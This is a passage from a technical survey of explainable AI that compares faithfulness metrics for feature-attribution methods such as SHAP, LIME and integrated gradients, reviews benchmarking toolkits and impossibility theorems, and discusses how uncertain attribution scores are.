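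| Metric | Alpha, average colour as filling | The same without the edge detector | Random colours, without the edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores removed first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Lowest scores removed first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Single-pixel correlation | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Even the highest alpha, 0.48, is partly due to the edge detector, which usually ranked near the bottom. A low alpha doesn't always mean the metric is flawed, because one method may actually explain images of frogs better and another images of ships. In either case, a ranking averaged over a test set is a poor guide to which map to trust for a new image.

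The two orders of removal also produced opposite rankings. Gradient times input did well when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and came last when the lowest-scoring ones were removed first. Even the edge detector was among the best methods in the second test, because it gives low scores to large areas of plain colour, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information necessary for classification.

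For SHAP, the results of the two tests had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A large fall in the prediction is good in one test and bad in the other, so the tests tended to disagree about which images SHAP explained well. Some predictions probably fall a long way whichever pixels are removed first, so the metric partly depends on the image and not only on the explanation.

### Beating random scores

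*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) found a similar reversal for text. It compared four explanations of a prediction for the film review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME's explanation ranked last on sufficiency but first on a metric that counts how many top-ranked words must be removed before the predicted class changes.

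To decide between metrics, they defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric $F$ picks the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

Here $u\succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u\succ_F v$ means that $F$ gives $u$ the better score. Since nobody knows which explanation is more faithful, Chan and colleagues took $u$ from an established attribution method and filled $v$ with random numbers. They proved that if $u$ is more faithful with probability above $1-\varepsilon$ in every pair, this substitution changes the diagnosticity by less than $\varepsilon$.

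One study compared six metrics on three text datasets with two kinds of network. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best and needed few runs of the model. Two correlation metrics also looked promising but were slow. Metrics that record only whether the predicted class flips did worst. Ties may explain part of this, since removing a single word seldom flips a prediction, and without a flip the two explanations being compared get the same score.

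The weak point is the assumption that $\varepsilon$ is small, which Chan and colleagues make because real methods, unlike random numbers, depend on the model. But some real methods did worse than a random ranking in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test, and a study of metrics ought to determine whether the fault lay with the methods or the test.

Later results for the two recommended metrics were less encouraging. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports an average diagnosticity of 0.394 for a normalized version of comprehensiveness and 0.349 for sufficiency. Softened versions, which take the size of the attribution scores into account, reached 0.529 and 0.462. Random guessing would score 0.5 if there were no ties. The metrics still disagreed about which attribution method was best.

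*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) replaces the assumption about $\varepsilon$ with an intervention. The experimenter edits a language model, which gives grounds for knowing which of two written explanations fits it. The method covers written explanations rather than attributions, but it resembles planting a cause in the data.

A metric can also score an explanation poorly when the explanation is known to be right. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024), perfectly faithful explanations averaged only 0.79 on faithfulness correlation and 0.78 on a related metric, with standard deviations of about 0.3. A third metric, based on removing regions, indicated very low faithfulness. Some shortfall is expected, since exact Shapley values got a correlation of 0.97 in the four-patch example, but a standard deviation of 0.3 is much harder to explain.

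### Small disturbances and large ones

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, built MetaQuantus, a program that tests a metric by adding noise to the input or to the network's weights. The noise is either minor, which leaves the predicted class unchanged, or disruptive, which changes it. After minor noise, the metric should give similar scores and rank the attribution methods in the same order, while after disruptive noise its scores should change and get worse. Each of these four requirements yields a number between 0 and 1, and the average is the metric's overall result.

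One study tested ten metrics, two for each of five properties, on four image datasets. On ImageNet, pixel flipping, a form of deletion, scored 0.70 overall and faithfulness correlation scored 0.48.

The most informative result is how stable the rankings were. The ImageNet experiment ranked three attribution methods. With pixel flipping, about 71% of the ranks stayed the same under minor noise. With faithfulness correlation, only 34% stayed the same in one version of the test and 33% in the other. Randomly shuffling three methods leaves a third of them in place on average, so the faithfulness correlation rankings were about as stable as random ones. Faithfulness correlation draws random subsets of pixels, so some of this instability might appear even without added noise.

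The overall results are harder to interpret because one of the four numbers is an average p-value, from a test of whether minor noise shifted the metric's scores. If the noise caused no systematic shift, the p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. A good metric would therefore get about 0.5, not 1, and 16 of the 20 ImageNet values are between 0.39 and 0.59.

The disruption test has a more basic problem, because MetaQuantus recomputes the explanation for the disturbed network. In a linear model with no constant term, gradient times input still accounts for every output exactly after the weights are scrambled, so a correct faithfulness metric should not give it a lower score.

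Stability is not enough to show that a metric is valid. The complexity metric measures how widely an attribution spreads its scores, and its calculation does not use the model. Even so, its rankings did not change at all under minor noise. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may not be valid.

### Benchmarks across many models and methods

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 attribution methods using 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional medical scans and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. It tested whether each method's ranks under different metrics of the same property varied less than random ranks would. On images, the metrics agreed about expected gradients and two SHAP methods in a large majority of cases, but about occlusion, gradient times input and two other methods in only about 27% of cases.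 Changing the network or the dataset had little effect on how much the metrics disagreed.

The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrust the result, which may reflect a shared flaw. These metrics treat every pixel separately, so a compact patch of high scores counts as more complex than a few scattered dots, although most people would surely find the patch easier to read.

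Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, ran a similar comparison on models that read scanned documents, with 13 attribution methods, 17 metrics, four models and eight datasets. They found much more agreement. Five faithfulness metrics, among them sufficiency, faithfulness correlation and a version of deletion, correlated strongly in how they ranked the methods. Two others correlated with none of the rest:

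- Monotonicity requires the output to change in one direction throughout as features are removed or restored. It gives a 1 or a 0, and since the slightest wobble in the curve means a 0, nearly every explanation got one.
- Infidelity, with noise added to the inputs, gave almost the same value to every method except the two based on attention.

This is compatible with the results of Tomsett and colleagues, who computed correlations over individual images. Saifullah and colleagues compared rankings of methods across datasets, where much of the variation between examples averages out. *DocXEval* also used the same filling for every metric that needs one, and some of its five metrics are closely related, including two that use the same deletion curve.

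Results on tabular data are less clear-cut. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (May 2026), Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues applied five metrics to three attribution methods, using three types of model and 32 datasets. The averages below come from models with F1 scores between 60% and 65%, for examples that all three models classified correctly. Feature ablation means occluding one column at a time.

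| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.99 | 0.18 |

The first two metrics are both meant to measure faithfulness, but the gap between the methods is enormous on one and almost zero on the other. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well on the first because the method and the metric both perturb features and record the change in output. Occlusion also scored as the most faithful method in *DocXEval*, perhaps partly for the same reason. Average sensitivity instead measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and LIME does slightly better on it.

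Comparing results between datasets is risky too. Complexity had a correlation of 0.71 with the number of features, partly because its maximum value is the logarithm of that number.

### What the toolkits settle

Quantus, a software library that several of these studies used, includes nine metrics for faithfulness, six for localization (whether the scores fall in a marked region), four for robustness and eight for other properties, according to Pereira and colleagues. Quantus accepts any explanation expressed as a list of scores. OpenXAI, a benchmarking toolkit, supplies datasets and trained models along with its metrics. With shared code and default settings, two laboratories can run the same calculation and get comparable numbers, which was hard when everyone wrote their own version of the deletion metric.

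However, defaults don't suit every kind of data. Quantus implements selectivity for images, so Pereira and colleagues had to reshape each table row into a four-dimensional array and treat its columns as pixels. Settings also matter, and the failure of infidelity in *DocXEval* was shown for only one kind of noise.

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, object that OpenXAI relies on synthetic data and that it is hard to align explanations with human judgement using Quantus. Their more serious concern is that researchers can adjust a metric's settings until their preferred method scores best. A library makes such choices easier to report, but developers must still decide which of nine faithfulness metrics fits their question.

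### A battery of metrics, or one chosen for the purpose

Tomsett and colleagues advise developers of attribution methods to use several metrics, since any one of them could mislead. Klein and colleagues go further and recommend a large and varied set, because a small one is easy to select in favour of a particular method. This is good protection against cherry-picking. The trouble starts when someone averages the results. Suppose three metrics rank three methods as follows:

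| Method | Comprehensiveness | Deletion | Sufficiency | Average rank | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.67 | 0.94 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.47 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 | 0.47 |

A and B tie on average rank, but A is the best at finding features whose removal hurts the prediction and the worst at finding a set that is enough on its own. The tie also depends on counting both comprehensiveness and deletion, which are nearly the same measurement. For the same explanations, dropping deletion puts B ahead, with an average rank of 1.5 against 2 for A. Adding a second deletion test that gives the same ranking as the first instead puts A ahead, with 1.5 against 1.75 for B.

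In Klein and colleagues' results for images, one attention-based method came first of 17 on three faithfulness metrics and last or next to last on three others. Its average rank of about 7.5 makes it look mediocre. Klein and colleagues also report the standard deviation, which at least helps readers spot such cases. They recommend expected gradients as a first choice because it ranks consistently near the top for faithfulness and robustness. On point clouds, however, its average faithfulness rank was 8 out of 14.

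Shanklin and colleagues argue that a metric should be chosen for its intended use. They break a faithfulness metric into three decisions: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Each decision should be justified by the setting. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital's label needs to know what happens when the label is removed, which comprehensiveness measures. An editor who wants the shortest passage that supports a prediction needs sufficiency. An insurer dividing up a premium needs a metric that uses the size of the scores.

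A metric can fit the question and still be unreliable, as faithfulness correlation was under minor noise. Letting people choose the metric also invites abuse, because a vendor can usually think of a use that justifies the metric that gives it the best score. As a compromise for language models, Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability in Practice*, propose combining a shared core of technical metrics with checks specific to a field such as medicine or finance.

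Choosing a metric to suit the intended use is better than averaging several, because an average of metrics that measure different things doesn't measure any of them. The developer should fix the metric, the values that replace removed features and the other settings before seeing any results, and should test the metric on the model in question. A few other metrics are worth reporting separately. For example, if method A ranks last on sufficiency, a reader who needs a short, self-contained reason for a prediction should be able to see that.

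## What has been proved about attributions and their metrics

The metrics still disagree in experiments, and Deng and colleagues conclude that experiments alone cannot settle disputes about faithfulness. They put more hope in proofs, which hold for every model and dataset that meets their assumptions. The best-known proofs so far are negative, showing that we cannot use attributions to answer certain questions about a model, or that two reasonable metrics must sometimes disagree.

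### Opposite models with the same scores

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that integrated gradients, SHAP and every other method with two common properties can do no better than random guessing on questions about how a model behaves near a given input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher income would improve the model's output.

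One property is completeness, so the scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. The other is linearity, which means that adding models together adds their attributions. The proof uses it for models of the form $f(x)=\sum_j g_j(x_j)$, where each feature has its own function. There, each feature's score depends only on that function, and completeness fixes the value:

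$$\phi_j=g_j(x_j)-\mathbb{E}\big[g_j(X'_j)\big]$$

Here $X'$ comes from the explanation baseline, which may be one input or a distribution of inputs. The formula uses only the value of $g_j$ at the input and its average value over the baseline, so it does not depend on whether $g_j$ rises or falls near the input.

The theorem also assumes that the baseline does not lie entirely inside the neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to include functions that behave in any chosen way near the input and change slope elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

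The proof changes the model outside the neighbourhood until the scores match. In an example with one feature, the input is 1, the baseline is 0, and the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Model A is $f(x)=x$. Model B rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.2 at $x=0.8$, then falls with a slope of −1, reaching 1 at $x=1$. Raising the feature slightly from 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so integrated gradients and SHAP give the feature a score of 1 for both.

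Anyone who has only the score must treat A and B alike. If they answer "rising" with probability $p$, they are right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1-p$. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability of a correct "yes" over all models that have the behaviour in question, and specificity the lowest probability of a correct "no" over all models that lack it. Then, for any way of turning scores into answers,

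$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Flipping a coin, without using the model, achieves equality. The same reasoning applies to the practical tasks of finding spurious features and telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

This is a worst-case result, and a trained network might not contain such bends. But the score can mislead on simple curves too. For $f(x)=x^2$ with a baseline of 0, the score is $x^2$, positive on both sides of zero, although raising the feature lowers the output whenever $x$ is negative. Bilodeau and colleagues analyse a simple polynomial case in which the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on eight datasets, complete and linear methods often did little better than guessing on trained models.

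The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It correctly gives 1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues show that it succeeds if the neighbourhood is small enough. In a wider neighbourhood, the slope at the input may poorly predict how the model behaves a short distance away.

### Misquotations, and a direct remedy

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that attribution methods with both completeness and linearity can be useless for certain inferences. For SHAP, they proved this only for the marginal version, which fills in missing features without regard to the others. Later papers often misdescribe the theorem. Sarpong and Commey write that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that completeness and linearity "cannot coexist", but integrated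 gradients and SHAP have both.

Caraker and colleagues' own theorem concerns rankings of features across retrained models. Suppose two features are so strongly correlated that some equally good models rely more on the first and others more on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change the order of the two features between models, so it can't be stable. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it declares a tie, which gives up completeness. By "complete", Caraker and colleagues mean that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. The proof takes four lines, and they checked it with the proof assistant Lean.

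Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to say exactly what one wants to know and then ask the model. For models A and B, evaluating the output at 1.1 gives 1.1 and 0.9, which settles that the first rises and the second falls between those two points. For a broader question, such as what share of small random changes would raise the output, a developer can try many changes and count. By a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if the number of changes is

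$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence, the bound above requires 18,445 changes. An error of at most five points requires only 738. The guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues derive for their own version requires about 20,000 evaluations, which take little compute for a small credit model but a lot for a large language model. The first bound does not depend on the number of features, but if one change in a million triggers a disastrous output, 20,000 random changes will probably miss it.

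### Which assumptions restore information

The theorem depends on how freely a model can bend, so knowing that it cannot bend much should help. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, made this idea precise for tabular data. They start with the functions $\mathcal F$ that a user considers possible. Learning the prediction at $x_0$ narrows these down, and so may learning the explanation $\mathcal E$:

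$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad \mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}:\mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

An explanation that rules out some functions counts as informative only if, with some positive probability, it reduces the number of ways the remaining functions could label a random sample of other points. This is a weak requirement, but Günther and colleagues proved that gradients don't meet it if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP doesn't meet it if the model could be any decision tree. Similar results hold for a finite number of explanations.

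Both methods become informative for simpler classes of models, SHAP for shallow trees and gradients for functions with low slopes and little curvature. For example, suppose a one-feature model outputs 1 at $x_0$, and the absolute values of its slope and second derivative never exceed 3 and 1 respectively. From the prediction and these limits, a user knows that the output half a unit to the right is between −0.5 and 2.5. If the user also learns that the slope at $x_0$ is 2, the range shrinks to between 1.875 and 2.125. Without the limits, the output there could be anything, even if the user knew the gradient. So a developer who wants people to draw conclusions from a gradient would have to tell them how smooth the model is, which few developers know.

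*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives an impossibility result that holds even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and contrasts this with Bilodeau and colleagues' assumption of complicated models. For example, take the product $f=x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$. Setting $x_1$, $x_2$ or both to zero lowers the output by 1 each time. To predict all three drops, separate scores $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ would each have to equal 1 and also sum to 1, which is impossible. Whatever the scores, the three absolute errors add up to at least 1. A single score of 1 for the pair, removed when either feature is set to zero, predicts all three drops exactly. *Sum-of-Parts* proves a positive result for grouped attributions of this kind, but a person or an algorithm still has to find the right groups.

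### Eight methods and their neighbourhoods

Scores that are wrong for one neighbourhood may be right for another. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that eight attribution methods all do a version of what LIME does openly. Each finds the linear model $g$ that best imitates $f$ on altered copies of the input:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi)$$

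Here $\xi$ is a random alteration, $\mathcal Z$ is its distribution, which defines the neighbourhood, and $\ell$ measures the mismatch. The methods differ only in these choices. For six of them, they are:

| Method | Altered copies | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The input plus a tiny amount of noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | The input plus more noise | Slopes |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input, scaled by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
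| Occlusion | One feature switched at a time | Outputs |
| LIME | Random sets of features switched off, with more weight on copies near the input | Outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Random sets of features switched off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |

The other two are a variant of LIME and gradient times input. Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation don't fit the scheme.

Models A and B look less paradoxical in these terms. Integrated gradients fits a line over the whole interval from 0 to 1, where both models rise by 1. The score correctly describes that interval, but the applicant asked about the interval from 0.8 to 1.2.

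Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no free lunch theorem. Let $d$ be the worst error, over all inputs, of the best possible linear model. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its worst error on some other neighbourhood is at least $d$. For example, if $f(x)=x^2$ between −1 and 1, the best line is flat at a height of ½ and its worst error is ½, so $d=½$. The explanation at $x=0$ is a flat line at height 0, which fits almost perfectly nearby but is off by 1 at either end.

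The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood only has to contain some input where the line fits badly, and that input may be far from anything the user cares about. The theorem is close to the observation that no straight line follows a curve everywhere, and it rules nothing out when the model is linear, because $d$ is then zero. It mainly shows that the question "Which method is best?" is incomplete without a specified neighbourhood.

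Han and colleagues propose choosing between methods by checking whether the explanation recovers the model when the model is itself linear, $f(x)=\sum_j w_jx_j$. The gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights $w_j$, whereas integrated gradients, LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion return $w_jx_j$. They therefore recommend the gradient and SmoothGrad for continuous data, and LIME, Kernel SHAP and occlusion for data made up of zeros and ones. They also warn that on–off methods can mislead on continuous data. With $f(x)=\sin(\pi x)$ at $x=1$, switching the feature to 0 leaves the output at 0, so the feature looks irrelevant even though the output swings between 1 and −1 as the feature varies.

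The recommendation to require the weights assumes a particular view of what the scores should mean, because the amounts $w_jx_j$ add up to the output and the weights don't.

An experiment by Han and colleagues shows how the same choice affects metrics. They trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country, explained 100 predictions, and altered the features with the lowest scores. If an attribution is good, this should barely change the output. When they set the features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. As with the baselines in the linear model earlier, methods did best when the test altered inputs in the same way they do.

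### Two metrics, opposite verdicts

Even with the model, the filling and the explanations all fixed, metrics can contradict one another. Take

$$f(x)=0.9\max(x_1,x_2)+0.1x_3$$

at $(1,1,1)$, where the output is 1 and a removed feature becomes 0. Either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough for most of the output, and $x_3$ adds a little.

| Selected features | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
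|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 0 | 0.1 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $\{x_1,x_2\}$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $\{x_1,x_3\}$ | 0.1 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness ranks $\{x_3\}$ above $\{x_1\}$, because removing $x_1$ doesn't change the output while $x_2$ is present. Sufficiency ranks $\{x_1\}$ above $\{x_3\}$, because $x_1$ alone preserves 0.9 of the output and $x_3$ alone preserves 0.1. The metrics also disagree on pairs of features. Comprehensiveness ranks $\{x_1,x_2\}$ above $\{x_1,x_3\}$, and sufficiency ranks them in the opposite order.

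Shanklin and colleagues proved that the conflict extends to infidelity. Their example has four features that are either on or off, and the output is 20 when all are on. Turning off the features one at a time lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scoring features of each for the metrics that need a selection:

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
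|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric has a different winner. The first attribution matches the four single falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0, but its two top features preserve only 1 of the 20 points by themselves. For any two of the metrics, some pair of attributions in the table comes out in opposite orders. (All three metrics can't disagree about one pair, since there are only two possible orders.)

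By design, turning on a feature in this example never lowers the output, and the calculation involves no random sampling. The reversals therefore can't come from noise or an oddly shaped model, though either might explain some of the disagreement that researchers have measured in experiments.

### A metric in three parts

The three decisions that Shanklin and colleagues find in every metric fit into one formula. For an explanation $e$ of the output at $x$,

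$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal A_{\,\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

where $\nu$ supplies the comparisons $\omega$ between the original and altered inputs, $\ell$ assesses the model's response to each, and $\mathcal A$ combines the results. They rebuilt eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five are:

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Combination |
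|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the selected features | Fall in output | None needed |
| Sufficiency | The selected features alone | Fall in output, with its sign reversed | None needed |
| Insertion | The top-ranked features restored, at several set sizes | Output | Average |
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Squared error of the predicted fall, with its sign reversed | Average |
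| Faithfulness correlation | Random subsets of a fixed size removed | The fall, paired with the summed scores | Correlation |

The table helps to locate the source of a disagreement between two laboratories that both report "faithfulness", since they may have tested quite different statements about the model. Comprehensiveness uses the explanation to choose which input to test, then assesses every explanation in the same way. Infidelity applies the same changes to the input for every explanation and measures how well each explanation predicts their effects.

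Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why metrics might disagree. Researchers might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, or they might measure the same quantity with different errors. The paper favours the third reason, which is that everyone requires an explanation to be accurate about the model's behaviour, but this requirement is incomplete because it doesn't specify what the explanation claims. Selecting $x_1$ in the example could mean that the output depends on $x_1$ when everything else is held fixed, which is false, or that $x_1$ is enough to produce most of the output, which is true. Once someone chooses a reading, the explanation is either accurate or not.

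The argument from the example is stronger than the one from the eight metrics. The framework includes only metrics that rely on the model's outputs at the original and altered inputs and on nothing else about the model, so they share a standard based on outputs, as expected. The view that a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation is a rival idea of faithfulness, and Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that such rivals are possible. They also leave open whether the choice of filling is part of the claim or part of how it is measured.

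Their view conflicts with Deng and colleagues' assumption that each prediction has one truly faithful attribution. For $0.9\max(x_1,x_2)+0.1x_3$, it is hard to see which score for $x_1$ would be the correct one. Removing $x_1$ has no effect, its presence can account for 0.9, and its Shapley value is 0.45.

### Could one metric become the standard?

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_3\}$ in opposite orders on the example, so no single metric can agree with both. A committee could combine them by multiplying comprehensiveness by a weight $w$ and subtracting $1-w$ times sufficiency. With equal weights, $\{x_1\}$ ranks higher, but once $w$ exceeds 8/9, $\{x_3\}$ does. The combined ranking therefore depends on $w$, and the meaning of "faithfulness" doesn't determine what $w$ should be.

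A standard could still help rule out bad explanations, because metrics that rank good explanations differently can all give a bad one a poor score. For example, if the model had a fourth feature with no effect, selecting it would give a comprehensiveness of 0 and a sufficiency of 1, both worse than the scores for $\{x_3\}$. A standard could also require authors to state all three choices and the filling, so that readers know which claim the authors tested.

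Attributions would still mislead some readers even if everyone agreed on how the model behaves. Suppose one sensor records a patient's temperature plus an error, $x_1=t+e$, and a second records only the error, $x_2=e$, which is unrelated to the temperature. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers the temperature exactly. It needs $x_2$ to do so, yet $x_2$ alone reveals nothing about the patient. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* collects proofs that Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients give suppressor variables nonzero scores, and lists pixel flipping among the procedures that also treat them as important. A developer debugging the model needs to see that it uses $x_2$, but a doctor looking for signs of disease could wrongly take a high score for $x_2$ to mean that the second sensor detects one.

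### Tasks with a definite answer

Well-specified tasks remain possible despite these theorems. Bilodeau and colleagues' result rules out an inference from scores, but the user can still query the model directly. Han and colleagues' theorem is no longer an obstacle once the user specifies a neighbourhood, and the rank reversals disappear once the user decides which claim to test. In the example, a single evaluation of the model shows that the answer to "Would the output stay above 0.5 if $x_1$ were 0 and nothing else changed?" is yes.

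The reply is correct, but people often turn to an attribution because they don't yet know what to ask. A developer who has never thought about hospital labels on X-rays won't test for them, but might after seeing a heat map with a bright corner. An attribution can be useful in this way without supporting any firm conclusion, provided someone then checks the suggestion directly. Günther and colleagues likewise see less of a problem in exploration and debugging than in legal or safety-critical settings, where the person receiving an explanation usually has no access to the model and has to take the scores as they are.

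Specifying the task can also be hard, since it includes choosing what replaces a removed feature. Shanklin and colleagues apply their framework to notices of refused credit, where the law and the purpose of the notice settle only some of the choices.

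## How uncertain an attribution is, and which inputs make a prediction uncertain

Even when the question is well specified, attribution scores may only be estimates. Suppose a loan applicant learns that debt contributed 0.30 to a refusal and income 0.25. If the software estimated these Shapley values by sampling, a second run might rank income first, and so might a second model trained on the same data. An interval around each score would show how reliable the ranking is. Researchers separately study which inputs make the prediction itself uncertain.

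### What can change a score

A score can vary for several reasons, and measuring each one takes a different kind of repetition.

| What varies | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| The orders, subsets or altered copies that the explainer samples | Rerun the explainer on the same model and input | More samples |
| The training examples that supply replacement values | Draw new examples and rerun | More examples |
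| The random start of training | Retrain on the same data and explain each model | Nothing the explainer can do |
| The training data | Resample the data, retrain and explain each model | More training data |
| Noise in the input | Redraw the input within its measurement error and explain each copy | Better measurements |
| The explanation baseline | Recompute with each baseline that suits the question | Nothing, because it is a choice |

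In *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos separate the first two rows, which people often lump together as the randomness of SHAP or LIME. They reduce each explanation to one number, the sum of the squared gaps between the full prediction and the predictions from the top one, two, three and more features. They then rerun the explainer 100 times and record how much this number varies. On three tabular datasets, it varied more when LIME used 10% of the background examples instead of all of them, and when SHAP sampled 20% of the subsets instead of 80%. The number therefore responds to randomness they added deliberately. But it depends only on the order of the attribution scores, so it can't provide an interval for an individual score.

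Calculating an attribution exactly removes sampling error but not other sources of uncertainty, such as measurement error in the inputs. For $f=2x_1+x_1x_2$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of exactly $2x_1+x_1x_2/2$, which is 3.5 at $(1,3)$. If a sensor measures $x_1$ with a standard deviation of 0.1, the score has a standard deviation of 0.35.

Which rows matter depends on how the reader uses the attribution. A loan applicant's rejection came from one model, so differences between retrained models are not errors in the explanation of that decision. But a biologist using attributions to find genes involved in a disease needs to know about those differences, because retraining the model might change which genes get high attributions.

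### How many samples a ranking needs

If a feature's marginal contributions have a standard deviation of 0.4 and the software samples 100 random feature orderings, the standard error of its estimated Shapley value is $0.4/\sqrt{100}=0.04$. A score of 0.30 then has a 95% interval of about 0.22 to 0.38.

Suppose a second feature has the same standard deviation and gets a score of 0.25 from its own 100 orders. The difference of 0.05 has a standard error of

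$$\sqrt{0.04^2+0.04^2}\approx 0.057$$

and a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16. The interval includes zero, so the data don't settle which feature ranks higher. To exclude zero, the number of orders $n$ for each feature must satisfy

$$1.96\times 0.4\times\sqrt{2/n}<0.05$$

which gives $n>491$, or about 500 orders each. Even that is optimistic. If the true difference is 0.05, about half of all repetitions with 500 orders would still fail to separate the features, and an 80% chance of success takes about 1,000. Ranking ten features involves 45 such comparisons, which calls for a stricter threshold and more orders again.

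The calculation assumes that the two estimates are independent. Software often scores all the features from the same orders, which saves model runs but makes the errors correlated. In the example $2x_1+x_1x_2$ at $(1,3)$, $x_1$ adds 2 and $x_2$ adds 3 when $x_1$ comes first, and they add 5 and 0 when $x_2$ comes first. The difference between them is therefore −1 or 5, with a standard deviation of 3. Scoring each feature from separate orders would reduce that to about 2.1, so sharing orders makes the ranking harder to establish in this example.

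None of this covers retraining. If $M$ is the trained model and $\hat\phi$ the estimated score, the total variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi\mid M)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi\mid M]\big)$$

If the exact score has a standard deviation of 0.10 across retrained models, the total standard deviation with 100 orders is about 0.108. With 10,000 orders, the sampling error falls to 0.004, but the total falls only to 0.100. An interval of ±0.008 would be correct for this model but would greatly understate how much the score could change if the model were retrained.

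### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

LIME and Kernel SHAP get their scores from a linear fit, and statisticians have long known how to put intervals around the coefficients of one. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, applied the Bayesian version of this. As before, $m$ lists which features stayed on and $z_m$ is the altered copy. They assume that

$$f(z_m)=\phi^\top m+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z_m)}\Big)$$

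where $\varepsilon$ is the error of the linear fit. Copies close to the input have large weights $\pi_x$, so the model expects smaller errors there. With the prior $\phi\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$ and a vague prior on $\sigma^2$, the scores given the copies follow

$$\phi\mid\sigma^2,\text{data}\sim\mathcal N(\hat\phi,\ V\sigma^2),\qquad V=(Z^\top\Pi Z+I)^{-1}$$

Here $Z$ stacks the lists $m$, and $\Pi$ has the weights on its diagonal. The centre $\hat\phi$ is the score LIME would give, so BayesLIME adds intervals without changing the scores. BayesSHAP uses the same equations with Kernel SHAP's weights.

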